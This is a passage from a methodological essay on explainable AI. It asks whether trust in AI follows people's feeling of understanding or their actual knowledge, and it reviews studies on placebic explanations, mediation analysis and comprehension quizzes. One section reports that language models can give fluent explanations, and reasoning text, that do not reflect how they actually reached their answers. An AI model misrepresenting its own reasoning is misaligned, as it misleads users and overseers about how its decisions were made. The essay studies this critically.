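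The analysis uses *changes* in each person's ratings, so any rival explanation must also involve something that the text changed in that person and that affected both answers. The usual account, that perceived understanding causes trust, fits about as well as the account based on a shared impression. The idea that trust came first is harder to reconcile with the first-pass results.

### Designs that could separate the accounts

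The easiest improvement is to add a few questions about other possible causes of trust, such as perceived accuracy, reassurance and liking. If perceived understanding still predicts trust when the statistical model includes those ratings, it becomes less plausible that these other factors explain the link.

The result depends, though, on how well the extra questions measure the rival cause. Suppose that a shared impression supplies 77 percent of the variance in both understanding and trust, and that understanding has no effect on trust. If a researcher controls for the impression using a measure with a reliability of 0.7, which many researchers would accept, the standardized path from understanding to trust falls only from 0.77 to about 0.50. The researcher could easily report, wrongly, that understanding matters "even after controlling for overall impression."

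Adjusting for perceived accuracy can also remove a real effect. If the officer thinks the model is accurate because she feels she understands it, and trusts it because she thinks it is accurate, then holding perceived accuracy constant hides part of the effect of perceived understanding. The regression is consistent with either perception coming first, so the researcher needs some other reason to decide the order.

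It also helps to ask participants a question that the explanation should not affect, such as whether the system loads quickly. If ratings on that question rise along with trust when the explanation is shown, the size of the rise gives a rough estimate of the halo effect.

Measuring understanding and trust at separate times helps show which comes first. A bank could ask about understanding on Monday and trust on Friday, so that a passing good mood would not raise both ratings. It should ask both questions on both days, so that the analysis can check whether Monday's understanding predicts how trust *changes* by Friday, and whether Monday's trust predicts changes in understanding. This requires a second session, and some people will drop out before it. Nobody knows the right gap between sessions, and if trust follows understanding within seconds, a four-day gap may miss the effect. A lasting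 good impression would still affect every answer.

The most direct remedy is to randomise the mediator, by changing how well people feel they understand the system without changing anything else. This carries out the second randomisation, which sequential ignorability only assumes has in effect taken place. It is difficult because most ways of increasing this feeling also provide information, make the system look better or encourage people to study it for longer. Any of these could affect trust separately, so the experimenter needs to check for them.

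Even a perfect manipulation of perceived understanding would not show how much of an explanation's effect passes through it. Keele, Tingley and colleagues state in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention* that randomising both the treatment and the intermediate variable is insufficient. A hypothetical bank shows one reason. Half its officers are new, and the explanation panel raises their perceived understanding by one point, but this doesn't affect their trust because they trust whatever the bank provides. The other half are veterans who would trust the model one point more for each extra point of understanding, but the panel teaches them nothing because they have used the model for years.

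In one experiment, the panel would raise understanding by 0.5 points on average. In another, which randomised the feeling of understanding, each extra point would raise trust by 0.5 points on average. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.25, yet the panel has not raised any officer's trust this way, because the officers whose understanding it raised are not the ones whose trust depends on understanding. The bank could detect this by estimating both effects separately for new and experienced officers, but only because it knows which difference between its staff matters.

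## Raising perceived understanding without conveying more about the system

Suppose a bank adds a panel to its loan tool that reads, "The model flagged this application because of the details the applicant provided." An officer who reads it learns nothing about the model. If she then says she understands the model better and trusts it more, her trust cannot have increased because she learned more about the model.

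Several researchers have tried to raise people's feeling of understanding without telling them more about the system. Their experiments come closer than most XAI experiments to randomising that feeling alone, but even an empty panel can also make the bank seem open or the model seem professional. If ratings of understanding and trust both rise, the researcher has shown that trust can grow without people learning more about the system. To show that the feeling of understanding produced the trust, she also has to rule out these other impressions as the cause.

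### Why people feel they understand more than they do

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's tendency to believe they can explain how something works in more depth than they can. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002 by asking people to rate their understanding of everyday objects such as zips and can openers, write step-by-step explanations of a few of them, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a more recent study of the illusion, people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

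One likely reason is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker asks, "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. A loan officer who finds her tool easy to operate might agree that she understands how it works in the same loose sense. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also think they know whatever they could easily look up, which could become more common as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get.

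### Explanations with no content

A *placebic* explanation has the form of an explanation but tells people nothing new. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Langer and her colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60 percent of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 percent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which everyone at a photocopier has to do.

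Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried this with a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They randomly assigned 30 people, all with a background in IT, to a version with no explanations, placebic ones or fuller ones. Participants entered the details of an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, then chose her meals from the app's suggestions. A typical placebic text was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The fuller texts mentioned calorie needs, body mass index and the system's certainty.

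Afterwards, participants rated their understanding and trust on five-point scales. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed or strongly agreed with three of the statements, and how many chose salad for lunch, as the app recommended.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Fuller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
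| Found the scope and content of the explanations just right | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues describe these results without testing their significance because the groups were so small. But Fisher's exact test, which works for small samples, suggests that the differences in understanding (p = 0.02) and trust (p = 0.005) between the placebic group and the group without explanations are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in salad choices is less certain (p = 0.09).

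The evidence that placebic explanations work as well as fuller ones is much weaker. Four of the ten people in each of those groups chose salad, but with groups this small, the true difference could be more than 40 percentage points in either direction. Average trust was 2.9 without explanations, 4.2 with placebic ones and 4.6 with fuller ones. Reliably detecting the 0.4 gap between placebic and fuller explanations would take roughly 35 people per group.

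Eiband and colleagues did not test what participants knew about the algorithm. The app was a mock-up with simulated recommendations, so even the fuller explanations described an algorithm that didn't exist, and participants in either group who felt they understood it were mistaken.

However, one of the placebic texts included a promise of a better outcome, though it explained nothing about how the app works. Participants read that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and all four people who chose salad in the placebic group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have trusted the app because it sounded effective, whether or not they felt they understood it. A better test would use a placebo with no claim about performance, or give every group the same claim.

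Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a placebic group as a baseline. Comparing real explanations with placebic ones would show what the content adds, and comparing placebic explanations with none would show the effect of merely having an explanation. In their data, average trust was 1.3 points higher with placebic explanations than with none, about three quarters of the 1.7-point gain with real explanations. Most XAI experiments compare an explanation with none, so they can't separate the two effects.

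### Explanations that nobody opens

People may read more into a placebic text than the researchers intended. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, avoided this problem by varying whether people believed they *could* get an explanation. They found that this belief alone gave people a sense of understanding the algorithm, even if they never opened the explanation and so learned nothing from it. This sense of understanding made people more willing to rely on the algorithm's decisions.

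They propose that access to an explanation makes people feel empowered, which makes them think they understand. The effect depended on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively. There is no obvious reason why it would if people were simply responding to the company seeming open. But feeling empowered could also increase reliance directly, because people who feel in control may be more willing to take a risk. In that case, the illusion of understanding would not account for all of the extra reliance.

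Ostinelli and colleagues call the reliance "unfounded", meaning that people had no good grounds for it, not that the algorithm's advice was bad.

The effect may help explain why, in the car insurance experiment by Nizette and colleagues, visitors who had to click a button to see the explanation reported about as much understanding as those who saw the short version automatically. If many of them never clicked, the button itself may have made them feel they understood. The experiment cannot confirm this because every group had a button or an explanation. But a bank that hides its panel behind a "show reasons" button should not take high ratings of understanding as evidence that officers read the panel.

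### Brief explanations that are true

Experiments with short but accurate explanations can show that a greater feeling of understanding goes with greater willingness to use a system, but they can't show that the feeling is false. The best-known examples are in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021), which reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people, followed by a field test with Google ads.

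In two of the experiments, participants considered having a doctor or an algorithm check their skin for cancer. Some saw a simple diagram of the process. The algorithm's diagram showed that the user takes a photo of a mole, and the software compares it with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles and rates the risk as low or high. The diagram left out nearly everything about how the software judges similarity, but it gave people some accurate information about the process.

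In one experiment, the diagram raised average perceived understanding of the algorithm from 4.20 to 5.71 on a seven-point scale, and willingness to use it from 4.61 to 5.31. In the other, perceived understanding rose from 4.50 to 5.92 and willingness from 4.66 to 5.49. For each extra point of perceived understanding, willingness rose by 0.46 points in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second.

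Both gains are differences between experimental groups, so this estimate, unlike a correlation between people's ratings, doesn't depend on confident people rating everything highly. But it estimates the effect of perceived understanding only if the diagram influenced willingness in no other way. That is doubtful, since a picture of software using whole libraries of mole images may also make the software seem accurate. People who saw the diagram also rated their understanding both before and after seeing it, while the control group rated it once. Some may have raised their second rating because they assumed they were supposed to have learned something.

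Low perceived understanding was not the only obstacle to using the algorithm. In the second experiment, people who saw the diagrams felt they understood the algorithm almost as well as they understood the doctor (a gap of 0.22, not significant), but they were still 0.58 points less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor. In the first experiment, the gaps in understanding and willingness both disappeared.

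For the field test, the researchers advertised SkinVision, a real app for detecting skin cancer. The control ad said the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The second ad said the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. Google displayed the ads 14,013 times over five days. People clicked on the second ad 6.36 percent of the time, compared with 3.29 percent for the control ad.

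This is one of the few results in this literature about actual behaviour, but that behaviour was only a click through to an app store, not downloading the app and using it for months. Nobody asked the people who saw the ads whether they felt they understood the algorithm, so the claim that this feeling caused the clicks rests on the earlier experiments. The more specific ad may also have seemed more credible or more relevant to what people had searched for. The two audiences may differ, too, unless the advertising platform shows each version to a random selection of people.

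Cadario and colleagues have evidence that a sentence or a diagram can increase both perceived understanding and interest in using medical AI. Their intervention experiments had no quiz after the diagram, so they do not show how much people learned. Someone who now thinks of the software as comparing photos has learned something true, but that seems too little to justify rating one's understanding 5.71 out of 7.

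### Thinking that one understands the human alternative

People usually choose between an AI system and a person, such as a doctor or an experienced colleague, so how well they think they understand the person also matters. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) argues that people overestimate their understanding of both, but more so for humans.

Three experiments, each with about 400 people, covered judges and algorithms that assess whether a prisoner would reoffend, recruiters and algorithms that assess video interviews, and radiologists and algorithms that read medical scans. Half the participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale straight away, and the other half had to write a detailed explanation of the process first.

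| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after writing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Writing an explanation lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the humans by about two points and the algorithms by about one. In the recruiting experiment, people still felt they understood the human better after writing, but the gap was much smaller.

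The task changed how well participants felt they understood judges and algorithms without teaching them anything about either. But participants were rating their own understanding, and a lower rating isn't necessarily accurate. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) reports that explaining one thing can also lower people's ratings of how well they understand something unrelated. Part of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence, not a result of participants noticing particular gaps in what they know.

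Bonezzi and colleagues think that people project their own way of making a decision onto other humans. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting whether someone will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are bad at it. Participants given the first message felt they understood judges better than those given the second (4.64 versus 3.76), but the message made no difference to how well they felt they understood an algorithm for the same task (3.99 and 3.96). So making people feel more competent at a task does not automatically make them feel they understand an AI system that performs it.

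*Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* reports another experiment, in which 300 people rated how well they felt they understood either a recruiter or an algorithm that screens interviews, then how much they would trust the decision if they had been rejected. Before giving their ratings, some of those assessing the recruiter wrote about how they differed from a recruiter. This lowered their sense of understanding the recruiter from 5.61 to 4.58, and their trust from 4.05 to 3.63.

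Participants in this experiment received no information about how the recruiter decides, yet their perceived understanding and trust fell together. In the mediation analysis, perceived understanding accounted for 0.30 of the 0.42-point fall in trust, and the rest was not significant. The experiment comes close to randomising perceived understanding itself. However, thinking about how a recruiter differs from oneself may also make the recruiter seem less sympathetic, which could lower trust without any change in perceived understanding.

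The result also concerns trust in a human rather than in AI. In the experiment on medical scans, the same writing task did not lower people's sense of understanding the algorithm (3.23 without the task and 3.51 with it), so it could not be used to test whether that feeling affects trust in AI. In the recruiting experiment, people trusted the algorithm 1.18 points less than the recruiter. Perceived understanding accounted for 0.44 points of that gap, or 37 percent, and something else about algorithms accounted for the rest.

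All these participants judged decision-makers they knew almost nothing about. Bonezzi and colleagues acknowledge that explaining how the algorithm or the human works could reduce or worsen the illusion.

### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models can write a convincing explanation for almost any answer, but the explanation may not match how the model arrived at that answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that faithfulness is separate from correctness. A model can faithfully describe the reasoning that led it to a wrong answer, or give a right answer with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it got there.

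A language model might write that it recommends rejecting a loan because of two missed payments, when the applicant's postcode had more influence. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) presents a way to detect such cases by comparing the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer with the concepts that its explanation mentions. Tests on three language models revealed patterns of unfaithful explanation. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that the reasoning text some models produce before they answer can also omit factors that affected the answer, even when it reads like a valid derivation.

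Unlike a placebic explanation, an unfaithful one has plenty of content. A reader can learn about loans or chemistry from it, but not how the system works, although she may think she has learned that too.

In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), nine participants mistook the supporting details in ChatGPT's responses for a somewhat faithful account of how it had arrived at its answers. One thought it "very clear" how ChatGPT had produced the answer. Another, who knew more about language models, disagreed, saying that the explanations describe how a normal person would reach the answer.

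*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Five groups of 25 people saw answers from the model DeepSeek R1. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's reasoning text, the third a summary of that text, and the fourth an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. The fifth saw arguments for and against each answer.

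V3 did not produce R1's answers, so its arguments could not be a record of how R1 reached them. Yet participants found R1's own reasoning text and the summaries of it less helpful for seeing how the AI had arrived at its answer than explanations written afterwards. If R1's reasoning text is even partly faithful, participants preferred explanations that contained less information about the system. Because participants were rating the explanations, these results measure perceived explainability rather than perceived understanding.

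People who saw V3's supporting arguments judged 66.0 percent of the answers correct, compared with 57.3 percent in the answer-only group. With about 200 judgements per group, that difference falls just short of statistical significance, even before accounting for each person making eight judgements. The arguments may also have persuaded people about the chemistry without affecting how well they felt they understood the AI.

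Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues that tested trust more directly. Users who saw only one kind of explanation trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones. If that result generalizes, developers cannot use trust ratings to determine whether users have learned anything true about how a language model works.

None of the groups in the exam experiment saw a placebic text, such as "The AI chose this answer after considering the question". Adding one and asking people how well they understood the AI would replicate the nutrition study much more closely.

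### When explanations leave trust unchanged or lower it

Other experiments with uninformative or misleading explanations found the opposite of a placebo effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to decide whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI's prediction. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful. They were less likely to follow the AI than the group without explanations, and participants tended to go with their own intuitions.

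In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) similarly found that participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, despite having seen how often it was right.

The results may differ because people could check these explanations against their own knowledge. Most people have opinions about songs and can see whether an explanation of an image makes sense. The placebic texts in the nutrition app gave no specific reasons, so people had nothing to disagree with. If this is right, an explanation that names a silly reason may damage trust more than one that names no reason, and a bank could raise its officers' trust by making its panel vaguer. But the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, including the task and the outcome. Spillner and colleagues looked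 at whether people followed the AI, while the clearest effects in the nutrition study were on questionnaires.

Genuine explanations can lower trust too. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose actions based on stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations of the program's behaviour reduced trust compared with no explanation, even though the program was trustworthy. Shorter "contrastive" explanations, which give the reason the program did one thing rather than another, led to higher trust than full ones, although participants did not consistently prefer them. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or complicated. They also cite an earlier experiment by Kaptein and colleagues, in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations told people what they already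 knew.

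## Testing demonstrated understanding next to perceived understanding

A researcher needs a test with right and wrong answers to tell whether an officer has learned how the loan model works or only feels that she has. If the same officers also rate their understanding and their trust, the researcher can compare how closely trust is related to test scores and to self-rated understanding.

### Four kinds of test

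Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, count a person as understanding an algorithm if she can see which attributes cause its output and can predict how the output would change in a different situation. Most tests cover only part of this. For the loan officer, they might look like this:

| Test | Sample item | What a right answer can miss |
|---|---|---|
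| Predict the output on a new case | "Will the model put this applicant's risk at 0–20, 21–40, 41–60, 61–80 or 81–100 percent?" | Whether she knows the reason, or simply judges applicants as the model does |
| Say which change would flip it | "Which would remove the flag: paying off one card, or two more years of credit history?" | Whether she knows what the same change would do for a different applicant |
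| Rank the features it uses | "Order these by their influence on the score: missed payments, credit history, debt." | Whether she knows how much debt is too much, and so what the model will do |
| Spot a case it will get wrong | "For which of these three applicants is the model most likely to be wrong?" | Whether she knows the model, or just knows a lot about lending |

Common sense can inflate the scores on all four. Most people would guess that missed payments make a flag more likely, even if they had never seen the model. To deal with this, Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes. They asked, for instance, how raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would change an applicant's chances, which people could answer only from what they had learned about the algorithm.

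Researchers also need to know what score a person would get without understanding the AI. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed 183 people photographs of meals and asked them to predict whether an AI would decide that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Participants saw the true fat content, and the AI was right 75 percent of the time, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 75 percent. The average score was 64 percent. On questions where the AI's explanation contained a mistake, people predicted its decision correctly only about 40 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

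Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, used a loan task much like the officer's. People explored a table of loan requests in which coloured cells showed how each detail had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They then answered eight prediction questions, six with five options and two with three. Guessing would give about 1.9 right answers on average (6/5 + 2/3). The 107 people who took part online averaged 2.66, and 40 others who worked with a moderator averaged 2.85. Someone who knew one answer in seven and guessed the rest would get roughly these scores. Just before the test, the online group had rated their understanding at 4.61 out of 7, where 4 meant that they understood the relative importance of the features.

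### A model with two mediators

To find out which kind of understanding carries the trust, a researcher can put both into one regression:

trust = c′ × explanation + b₁ × perceived + b₂ × demonstrated + error

Here b₁ is the extra trust that goes with one more point of perceived understanding among people who have the same test score and saw the same version of the screen. Likewise, b₂ is the extra trust that goes with one more right answer among people who feel they understand equally well. If the explanation raises perceived understanding by a₁ and test scores by a₂, its total effect on trust is:

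c = c′ + a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂

| b₁ | b₂ | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | About zero | Trust follows the feeling, and knowledge makes no further difference |
| About zero | Positive | Trust follows knowledge, and feeling sure adds nothing |
| Positive | Positive | Each adds something of its own |
| Positive | Negative | Feeling that one understands raises trust, while finding out how the system works lowers it |
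| About zero | About zero | Any effect on trust takes another route, such as reassurance |

A negative b₂ is desirable if the system is bad. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they truthfully revealed the bias.

The sign of b₂ depends on what there is to learn, so an average near zero can hide large effects in both directions. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) describes interfaces that showed people the trade-offs between versions of a prediction algorithm and improved their scores on a comprehension test. Afterwards, 22.3 percent of participants trusted the algorithm more and 25.1 percent trusted it less. If both groups changed their minds because of what they learned, knowledge mattered a great deal, but a single b₂ for everyone could still be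 close to zero. Researchers can avoid this by explaining a good model to some people and a bad one to others, then estimating b₂ separately for each group.

A positive b₁ with a b₂ of zero doesn't prove that the trust is unfounded either. Suppose the panel teaches the officer how the model works, and she trusts the model because she notices that she has learned something. Her knowledge then affects her trust only through her feeling of understanding, so b₂ is zero even though the feeling is well founded. In that case, people's ratings of their own understanding should at least rise with their test scores.

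Demonstrated and perceived understanding did not match in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021). In the experiment, 45 people imagined having diabetes and saw a system's insulin advice for 18 situations, with rules, examples of past cases or no explanation. They then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and picked the factor that had decided it. They also rated their own understanding by answering eight questions.

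The rules raised people's ratings of their own understanding and helped them pick the deciding factor, but did not significantly improve their predictions. One reason may be that the rules named the factor every time, so people could remember it without remembering the threshold at which it mattered. Ratings of understanding correlated at −0.007 with correct predictions and at 0.192 with picking the deciding factor. With so few people, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 and 0.45, so van der Waa and colleagues cannot rule out a moderate link.

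They did not measure trust directly. They tested whether people followed the advice in a separate experiment with 45 other participants, so nobody can use their data to check whether people who understood more also followed the advice more.

### An invented example

Suppose a bank tests its explanation panel on 200 officers and shows it to a random half of them. Every officer rates her understanding at 3 or 4 out of 5 and gets 4 or 7 questions right on a ten-question quiz. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

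| Understanding rating | Quiz score | Officers without the panel | Officers with the panel | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 | 50 | 3.5 |

The panel raises both kinds of understanding. The average rating goes from 3.4 to 3.7, so a₁ is 0.3, and the average quiz score goes from 4.9 to 5.8, so a₂ is 0.9. Trust rises from 3.20 to 3.35.

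But trust depends only on the rating. Officers who give themselves a 4 report half a point more trust than those who give themselves a 3, whatever they scored on the quiz. So b₁ is 0.5 and b₂ is zero:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.15

That is the whole gain in trust. The 20 officers who had the panel and felt they understood the model, but answered only 4 questions correctly, trust it exactly as much as the 50 who answered 7 correctly.

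If the bank had given only the quiz, it would have wrongly attributed 0.053 points of the gain, or 36 percent, to demonstrated understanding. Officers with high quiz scores also tend to rate their own understanding highly, so a regression without those ratings would count some of their effect as an effect of the quiz score. Likewise, if trust had depended only on the quiz score, a bank that used only the questionnaire would have wrongly attributed 36 percent of the gain to perceived understanding. Most studies of explanations and trust use only a questionnaire.

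Even with the two measures, the bank would not know why 30 more officers had both a high rating and a high score with the panel than without it. The panel may have taught them something, which then made them feel they understood, or it may have produced the knowledge and the feeling separately.

### When knowledge rises and trust does not

Cheng and colleagues measured perceived understanding, demonstrated understanding and trust in the same 199 people. Participants tried to work out how an algorithm sorts applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some used an interactive version, which let them change an applicant's details and see whether the decision changed, and some used a static version that they could only browse. Some people with each version also saw a bar chart of how the algorithm added up the weighted attributes. A control group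 saw only a list of the attributes.

The table gives the control group's average and how far the other groups differed from it. Everyone took the same 12-question quiz and could earn a bonus for right answers.

| Version | Quiz (out of 12) | Perceived understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.46 |
| Interactive with chart | +2.87 | +0.69 | +0.05 (not significant) |
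| Interactive without chart | +2.31 | +0.64 | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Static with chart | +1.34 | +0.30 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Static without chart | +0.55 (not significant) | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |

People clearly learned something from the interactive versions and felt they understood, but these versions took five to seven minutes longer. Neither version detectably raised trust. Some participants said they didn't want a machine to make this kind of decision, and more information about the machine would not change that.

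The abstract goes further and states that people's level of comprehension did not affect their trust. The published regressions do not test this, because they predict trust from the version people saw, their education and their technical literacy, and leave out the quiz scores and the ratings of understanding. So b₁ and b₂ remain unknown, although one more regression on the same answers would estimate them.

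The lack of an effect on trust is also weaker evidence than it looks. For the interactive version with the chart, the 95 percent interval for the effect on trust runs from about −0.46 to 0.56. This version raised perceived understanding by 0.69 points. If each point of perceived understanding added 0.4 points of trust, trust would rise by about 0.28 points, which is well inside that interval.

The quiz may have lowered trust too. One participant wrote that the "mystery variables" had a lot of weight, and that they couldn't fully trust the algorithm without knowing what these were. Cheng and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons because every group saw the unnamed attributes. But the control group saw only a list and couldn't tell how much weight these attributes had. People who understood the algorithm better were more likely to discover that weight, so hiding the names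 could have cancelled out some of the trust they gained in other ways.

One pattern in the data suggests that trust is more closely related to perceived understanding than to demonstrated understanding. People who rated their own technical literacy higher also rated their understanding higher and trusted the algorithm more, but did no better on the quiz. People with a bachelor's degree answered about one more quiz question correctly, but did not report more understanding or trust. One would expect this pattern if b₁ is positive and b₂ is close to zero. It could also mean that some people give high ratings on every question about themselves and technology.

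### When trust rises and predictions do not improve

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, every participant saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both, but trusted it slightly more with the similar plates (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale). Demonstrated understanding, at least as this test measured it, cannot explain the difference in trust.

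Buçinca and colleagues then asked 102 other people to judge the fat content themselves. Most had help from the AI, and 65 also saw its explanations. This time people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68) than when it showed similar plates (3.44), although they overruled its mistakes more often when it showed similar plates. They felt they understood its recommendations about equally well with both kinds of explanation, so perceived understanding does not explain the difference in trust either. The researchers suggest that the ingredient lists made the AI seem more competent because following them took more thought.

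In the comparison with 19 people who saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, perceived understanding also leaves much of the gain in trust unexplained. Explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.17 points, from 3.67 to 3.84, and trust by 0.39 points, from 3.17 to 3.56. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, each extra point of perceived understanding was associated with 0.68 points more trust. At that rate, perceived understanding would account for 0.12 points of the gain, less than a third. These figures are rough because the group without explanations was small. The significance tests also treat each person's many answers as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

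A recent experiment measured reliance in place of trust. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. They compared giving no explanation with three kinds:

- scores for the importance of each feature
- a *point counterfactual*, which gives one set of changes that would have lowered the AI's estimate by 50,000, such as a living area of 95 square metres where the house has 110
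- an *interval counterfactual*, which gives a range for each feature, such as 90 to 100 square metres

Each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none, and went through three rounds. In the first, people saw the AI's estimate of a house's price, along with any explanation, and guessed the true price. Those shown intervals made smaller errors than the control group. In the second round, everyone saw only the details of a house and guessed both its price and the AI's estimate, then saw the answers and any explanation. In the last round, they chose whether to estimate each price themselves or let the AI do it.

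People who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than the control group. The importance scores and point counterfactuals had no significant effect. When Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features, the effect of the intervals disappeared, because all the groups then chose the AI more than half the time. People who lack information about a house have good reason to doubt their own estimate, and an explanation may give them little further reason to choose the AI.

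Röber and colleagues conclude from the smaller errors in the first round that intervals improve "model understanding". But someone could guess the true price more accurately by staying closer to the AI's estimate, or by learning from the intervals how size affects prices, and still not know how the AI works. The second round was their direct test of knowledge about the AI, and the groups did not differ significantly in it. The researchers acknowledge that little understanding carried over. They also claim that intervals are clearly superior, although the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

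So the intervals made people rely on the AI more without making them detectably better at predicting it. A feeling of understanding could explain this, but Röber and colleagues report no ratings of understanding that would test that explanation. Their analysis of people's choices also leaves out how well each person had predicted the AI, so it doesn't give a value for b₂.

### Fitting both kinds of understanding to the same people

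A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests perceived and demonstrated understanding as competing mediators of trust. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that people who could explore counterfactuals interactively rated their trust and understanding higher than people who saw static explanations. This differs from Cheng and colleagues' result for trust. However, ratings alone cannot show whether the more trusting participants understood more.

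The two-mediator model is likely to be biased towards perceived understanding. People rate their understanding and their trust on the same kind of scale, so a habit of ticking "agree" raises b₁ but not b₂. A short quiz is also a noisier measure than a good questionnaire. Suppose the two kinds of understanding each have a true standardised path of 0.33 and correlate at 0.2. If reliability is 0.9 for the questionnaires and 0.5 for the quiz, the regression will give about 0.33 for perceived understanding and 0.22 for demonstrated understanding. A longer quiz or a statistical correction for reliability would reduce the gap.

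The order of the questions also matters. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, which explanation people trusted more depended on whether they were predicting the AI's decisions or making their own. A prediction test makes people study explanations they might otherwise skim, so giving it before the trust questions can change the trust it is supposed to explain.

Feedback has an even clearer effect. In the online group tested by Chromik and colleagues, average perceived understanding was 4.33 before people saw any explanations and 4.75 after they had explored them. Taking the test barely changed it, but it fell to 3.64 when people saw their results. A researcher should therefore give the test after both sets of ratings and show people their scores only at the end.

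Even then, b₁ and b₂ would not be causal estimates, because people's knowledge and feelings would not be randomly assigned. An experimenter could get closer to causal estimates by using explanations that mostly affect one or the other. A placebic text might raise the feeling of understanding without adding knowledge. The bar chart in the admissions experiment did nearly the opposite. People who had the chart answered more quiz questions correctly than people who didn't (0.56 more with the interactive version and 0.79 more with the static one), but their ratings of understanding were almost the same. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the algorithm's complexity made people less sure of what they had learned.

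If only the placebic text raised trust, that would suggest that perceived understanding matters, whereas an increase from the chart alone would suggest that actual understanding does, although either might also raise trust by making the system seem more open or more accurate. In the admissions experiment, among people who used the interactive version, those with the chart reported 0.19 points less trust than those without it. Among people who used the static version, those with the chart reported 0.22 points more, so on average the chart made almost no difference. With about 40 people in each group, both gaps could easily be due to chance, and detecting them reliably would take roughly 500 people per group.

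## Measuring whether people rely on the right advice

A loan officer may be able to predict what the loan model will do and still not know when it is wrong. Her understanding affects the applicants and the bank only through what she does with the model's advice. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers give people cases with known answers, such as old loans that customers repaid or defaulted on. They then record separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

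### Two acceptance rates

Suppose the model advises "will repay" or "will default" on each application and is right 80 percent of the time. The officer accepts a share *a* of its right advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice. With only two possible answers, she is right whenever she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. If the model's accuracy is *p*, hers is:
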